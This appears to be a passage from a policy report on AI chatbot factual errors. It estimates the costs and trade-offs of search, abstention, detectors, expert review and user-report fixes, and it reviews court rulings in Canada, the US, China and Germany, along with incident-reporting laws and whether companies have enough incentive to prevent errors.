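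In the worst case, all three measures miss the same errors, so search already fixes every error that abstention and the detector could have caught. Those two then withhold about 950,000 correct answers a day without preventing any more errors. Testing each measure separately would not reveal this, so the company has to test them together.

Even if the misses are unrelated, the later measures lose more right answers for each error they prevent, because fewer errors are left to find. Abstention loses about four, and the detector loses more than seven. A second, slower check of the detector's 525,625 flagged answers would reduce this loss. If a model grader did this check, withholding 80% of the wrong answers and releasing 90% of the right ones, the detector stage would lose about 46,000 right answers instead of 463,000, but the service would end up with 75,000 errors instead of 62,500.

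### The bill for computation and checking

Search would cost about $100,000 a day, or 40 cents for each major error prevented, at the one cent per answer that Fan and colleagues paid in their fact-checking. The model would also have to process the search results, which would add 15 billion words a day at 1,500 words per question.

Abstention adds almost no computation once the developer has trained the model to do it. If a system that handles 10 million questions a day instead judged its uncertainty by generating ten extra answers per question, it would produce 100 million extra answers a day.

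The detector is cheap to run. At HaluGate's typical speed of 76 milliseconds per answer, it needs about 200 hours of processing to check the 9.4 million answers it receives each day. That requires about eight machines running around the clock, and more at busy times. Having a large model grade all of those answers would cost $94,000 to $282,000 a day, based on vLLM's estimate of one to three cents each. Grading only the flagged answers would cost about $5,000 to $16,000 a day.

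Expert checking is much more expensive. At an assumed rate of $120 an hour, a lawyer who needs five minutes per answer would cost $10 per check. Checking every answer would cost $100 million a day, but a random sample of 1,000 would cost $10,000 and would show whether the cheaper graders were working.

### Waiting for a report

A company could skip all this and fix errors when people report them. Suppose users report 1% of the wrong answers they receive, as in the earlier example of a report button, and the company fixes each mistake a week after the first report. If a mistake appears *d* times a day, the expected number of wrong answers delivered before the fix is about:

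100 + 7*d*

On average, it takes 100 wrong answers to produce one report. A mistake that appears 1,000 times a day reaches about 7,100 people, nearly all of them while the company is working on the fix, so faster repairs help. A mistake that appears once a day reaches about 107 people, and faster repairs hardly help because over three months pass before anyone reports it.

If the company's fixes all take effect after a week and eliminate a fifth of daily errors across the whole service, users will receive 12.7 million wrong answers in the first 30 days, 3.5 million of them before any fix. Search alone, in place from the first day, would reduce the total to 7.5 million and give more right answers. To match that total over the same 30 days, the fixes would have to eliminate about 65% of daily errors.

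The comparison is less one-sided when the company adds all three measures. If the measures miss errors independently of one another, they cut the month's errors to 1.9 million, but users get 23 million fewer right answers than with the fixes alone, or about two right answers lost for each error prevented.

Fixes can also correct errors that the other measures all miss, such as those from a false source, and a narrow fix loses few right answers. These totals don't reflect either benefit. A company would do best to turn on search first and then use reports to find what search gets wrong.

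### What courts have made companies pay

Court rulings affect whether these measures are worth buying, because a company gains more from a precaution that courts will count in its favour after an error.

Air Canada had to pay a customer who relied on its chatbot's incorrect answer. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website after his grandmother died in November 2022. Its answer was that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy of not accepting claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights for C$1,630.36 and couldn't get the reduced fare afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

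Precautions could have helped Air Canada, because the legal test was whether it had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. A representative had responded to the complaint by admitting that the chatbot's words were misleading and saying the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the tribunal still held the airline liable. The law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. That matters little for later cases, since the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whatever produced it.

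OpenAI's precautions counted strongly in its favour in a US defamation case. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us*, lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't shown any damage.

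Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* reports that the judge found OpenAI had exercised reasonable care through "industry-leading efforts" to reduce hallucination and repeated warnings to users. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make errors. The judge replied that this rule would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it was.

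The ruling is weak evidence of how much care is enough. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done and did not challenge OpenAI's expert. He would have lost on the other two grounds anyway, since Riehl didn't believe the answer and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

The Hangzhou Internet Court also gave the provider credit for its precautions in China's first ruling on a provider's liability for hallucination. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a user surnamed Liang was researching universities for a sibling's application when the chatbot gave false information about a campus, insisted that it was right, and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025.

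The judgment is not public, but lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe its reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. The court found none, because the company had displayed prominent warnings, completed the required security filings and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. It said a general chatbot's safeguards need only match the average market level, but services in areas such as healthcare must do more. Liang also hadn't shown any actual harm.

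A second Chinese case shows that these precautions don't always protect a company. In September 2024 the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang found that Baidu's AI search answers included a claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, alongside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robes. *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (法治日报 [*Legal Daily*], 2026) reports that he complained repeatedly but the claim never fully disappeared. In court, Baidu made essentially the reactive argument that hallucinations are unforeseeable accidents of an early technology and that a company should not be liable for them.

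The courts rejected that argument and found Baidu at fault. But they refused to award Li money, partly because the technology was young and partly because Baidu had taken remedial steps. According to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), the appeal court stopped short of strict liability, which would have made fault irrelevant. *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (网易 [NetEase], September 2026) reported that Li had received a written apology and that Baidu's AI seemed to be blocking his name. If so, Baidu chose the same blunt remedy OpenAI used for Brian Hood.

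Precautions mattered least in a German case. In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews described a Munich publishing house as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. None of the cited pages made that link. On 28 May, the regional court in Munich prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. In its judgment, LG München I (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so the protection that search engines have for other people's pages didn't apply.

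The order the publisher sought does not depend on fault, so even an excellent testing programme would not have been a defence. The court concluded that Google could have compared the summary's statements with the pages they came from, which is the comparison that detectors such as HaluGate make. It also noted that Google hadn't shown that it had checked the damaging claims in any way. The court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links, holding that this doesn't excuse a false statement which readers have no reason to doubt.

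The publisher's lawyers complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. A similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the hearing, the text had changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still granted the order because Google had given no binding promise and its system might generate the claims again.

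The ruling does not cover damages, which the publisher did not seek. German law generally requires fault for damages, so precautions could still matter in a claim for money. Because the publisher had already complained, the court also left open whether a company has to check a summary before anyone complains. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* describes an earlier Frankfurt decision, which accepted that a false summary could be unlawful but dismissed the claim because the summary turned out not to be false.

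Of these five lawsuits, only Moffatt's ended in compensation. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as making businesses pay for invented answers, but the businesses in these cases paid little. The tenant would have a better claim than Walters or Liang in one respect, because she believed the answer and lost her home. She would probably still have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it. That could be very hard if the standard is what other companies do and none of them checks eviction deadlines.

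### Whether anyone has to report an error

Laws on AI incidents mostly don't cover ordinary factual errors. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that cause death or serious harm to health or property. A false drug dose that killed someone could qualify, but a wrong appeal deadline very probably would not. The Munich court found that the Act left the publisher's existing legal rights in place and added only a way to complain to a regulator.

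California's 2025 law on frontier AI is narrower. It covers critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot could mislead thousands of voters or tenants without falling under the law.

Voluntary records define incidents more broadly. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, classifies Baidu's false claim about Li as an AI incident because it damaged his reputation. But the entry depends on press coverage of a lawsuit, and most errors receive no press coverage.

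### Whether companies have enough reason to prevent errors

Companies may underinvest in preventing errors because they pay for prevention while users bear most of the harm. In the invented service, search costs the company 40 cents per major error prevented. Moffatt lost about US$480. If even one major error in 1,200 costs someone that much, search saves users more than the company spends on it. But the company would avoid little in compensation, because few people will pursue a few hundred dollars for as long as Moffatt did, whose ruling came 15 months after the flights.

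A fault standard may also reward the wrong precautions. Warnings cost almost nothing and helped the companies in both Georgia and Hangzhou. Rewarding warnings has the benefit of encouraging companies to disclose their products' flaws, as a commentary from AEI, an American think tank, points out, but a company can disclose a flaw without fixing it. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that relying on industry standards is also a problem because OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

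The opposing argument is that companies don't need courts to make them careful, because errors lose them customers and embarrass them. The best evidence is that companies already pay for search. ChatGPT browses the web by default, although no court ordered OpenAI to provide that. Google changed AI Overviews within about a week of public mockery, and OpenAI advertises falling error rates when it launches models. Business customers can put more pressure on these companies than individuals can, since an airline that is liable for its chatbot has good reason to test competing models and switch to the most accurate one.

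Competition reduces only the errors that customers notice, and a voter who gets a plausible but wrong deadline may keep using the chatbot. In the October 2026 test of voting questions, some products still did several times better than others, so competition had evidently not closed the gap by the time people were deciding how to vote.

Reputation offers even less protection to people who aren't customers. Switching to a better chatbot would not have helped Walters, Li or the Munich publisher, because other people were asking the questions. Companies therefore probably underinvest in reducing unnoticed errors and false claims about third parties. Liability could correct this if victims learned of the error and could prove their loss. Independent audits of everyday answers would also help, because customers could then compare products on errors they wouldn't notice themselves.
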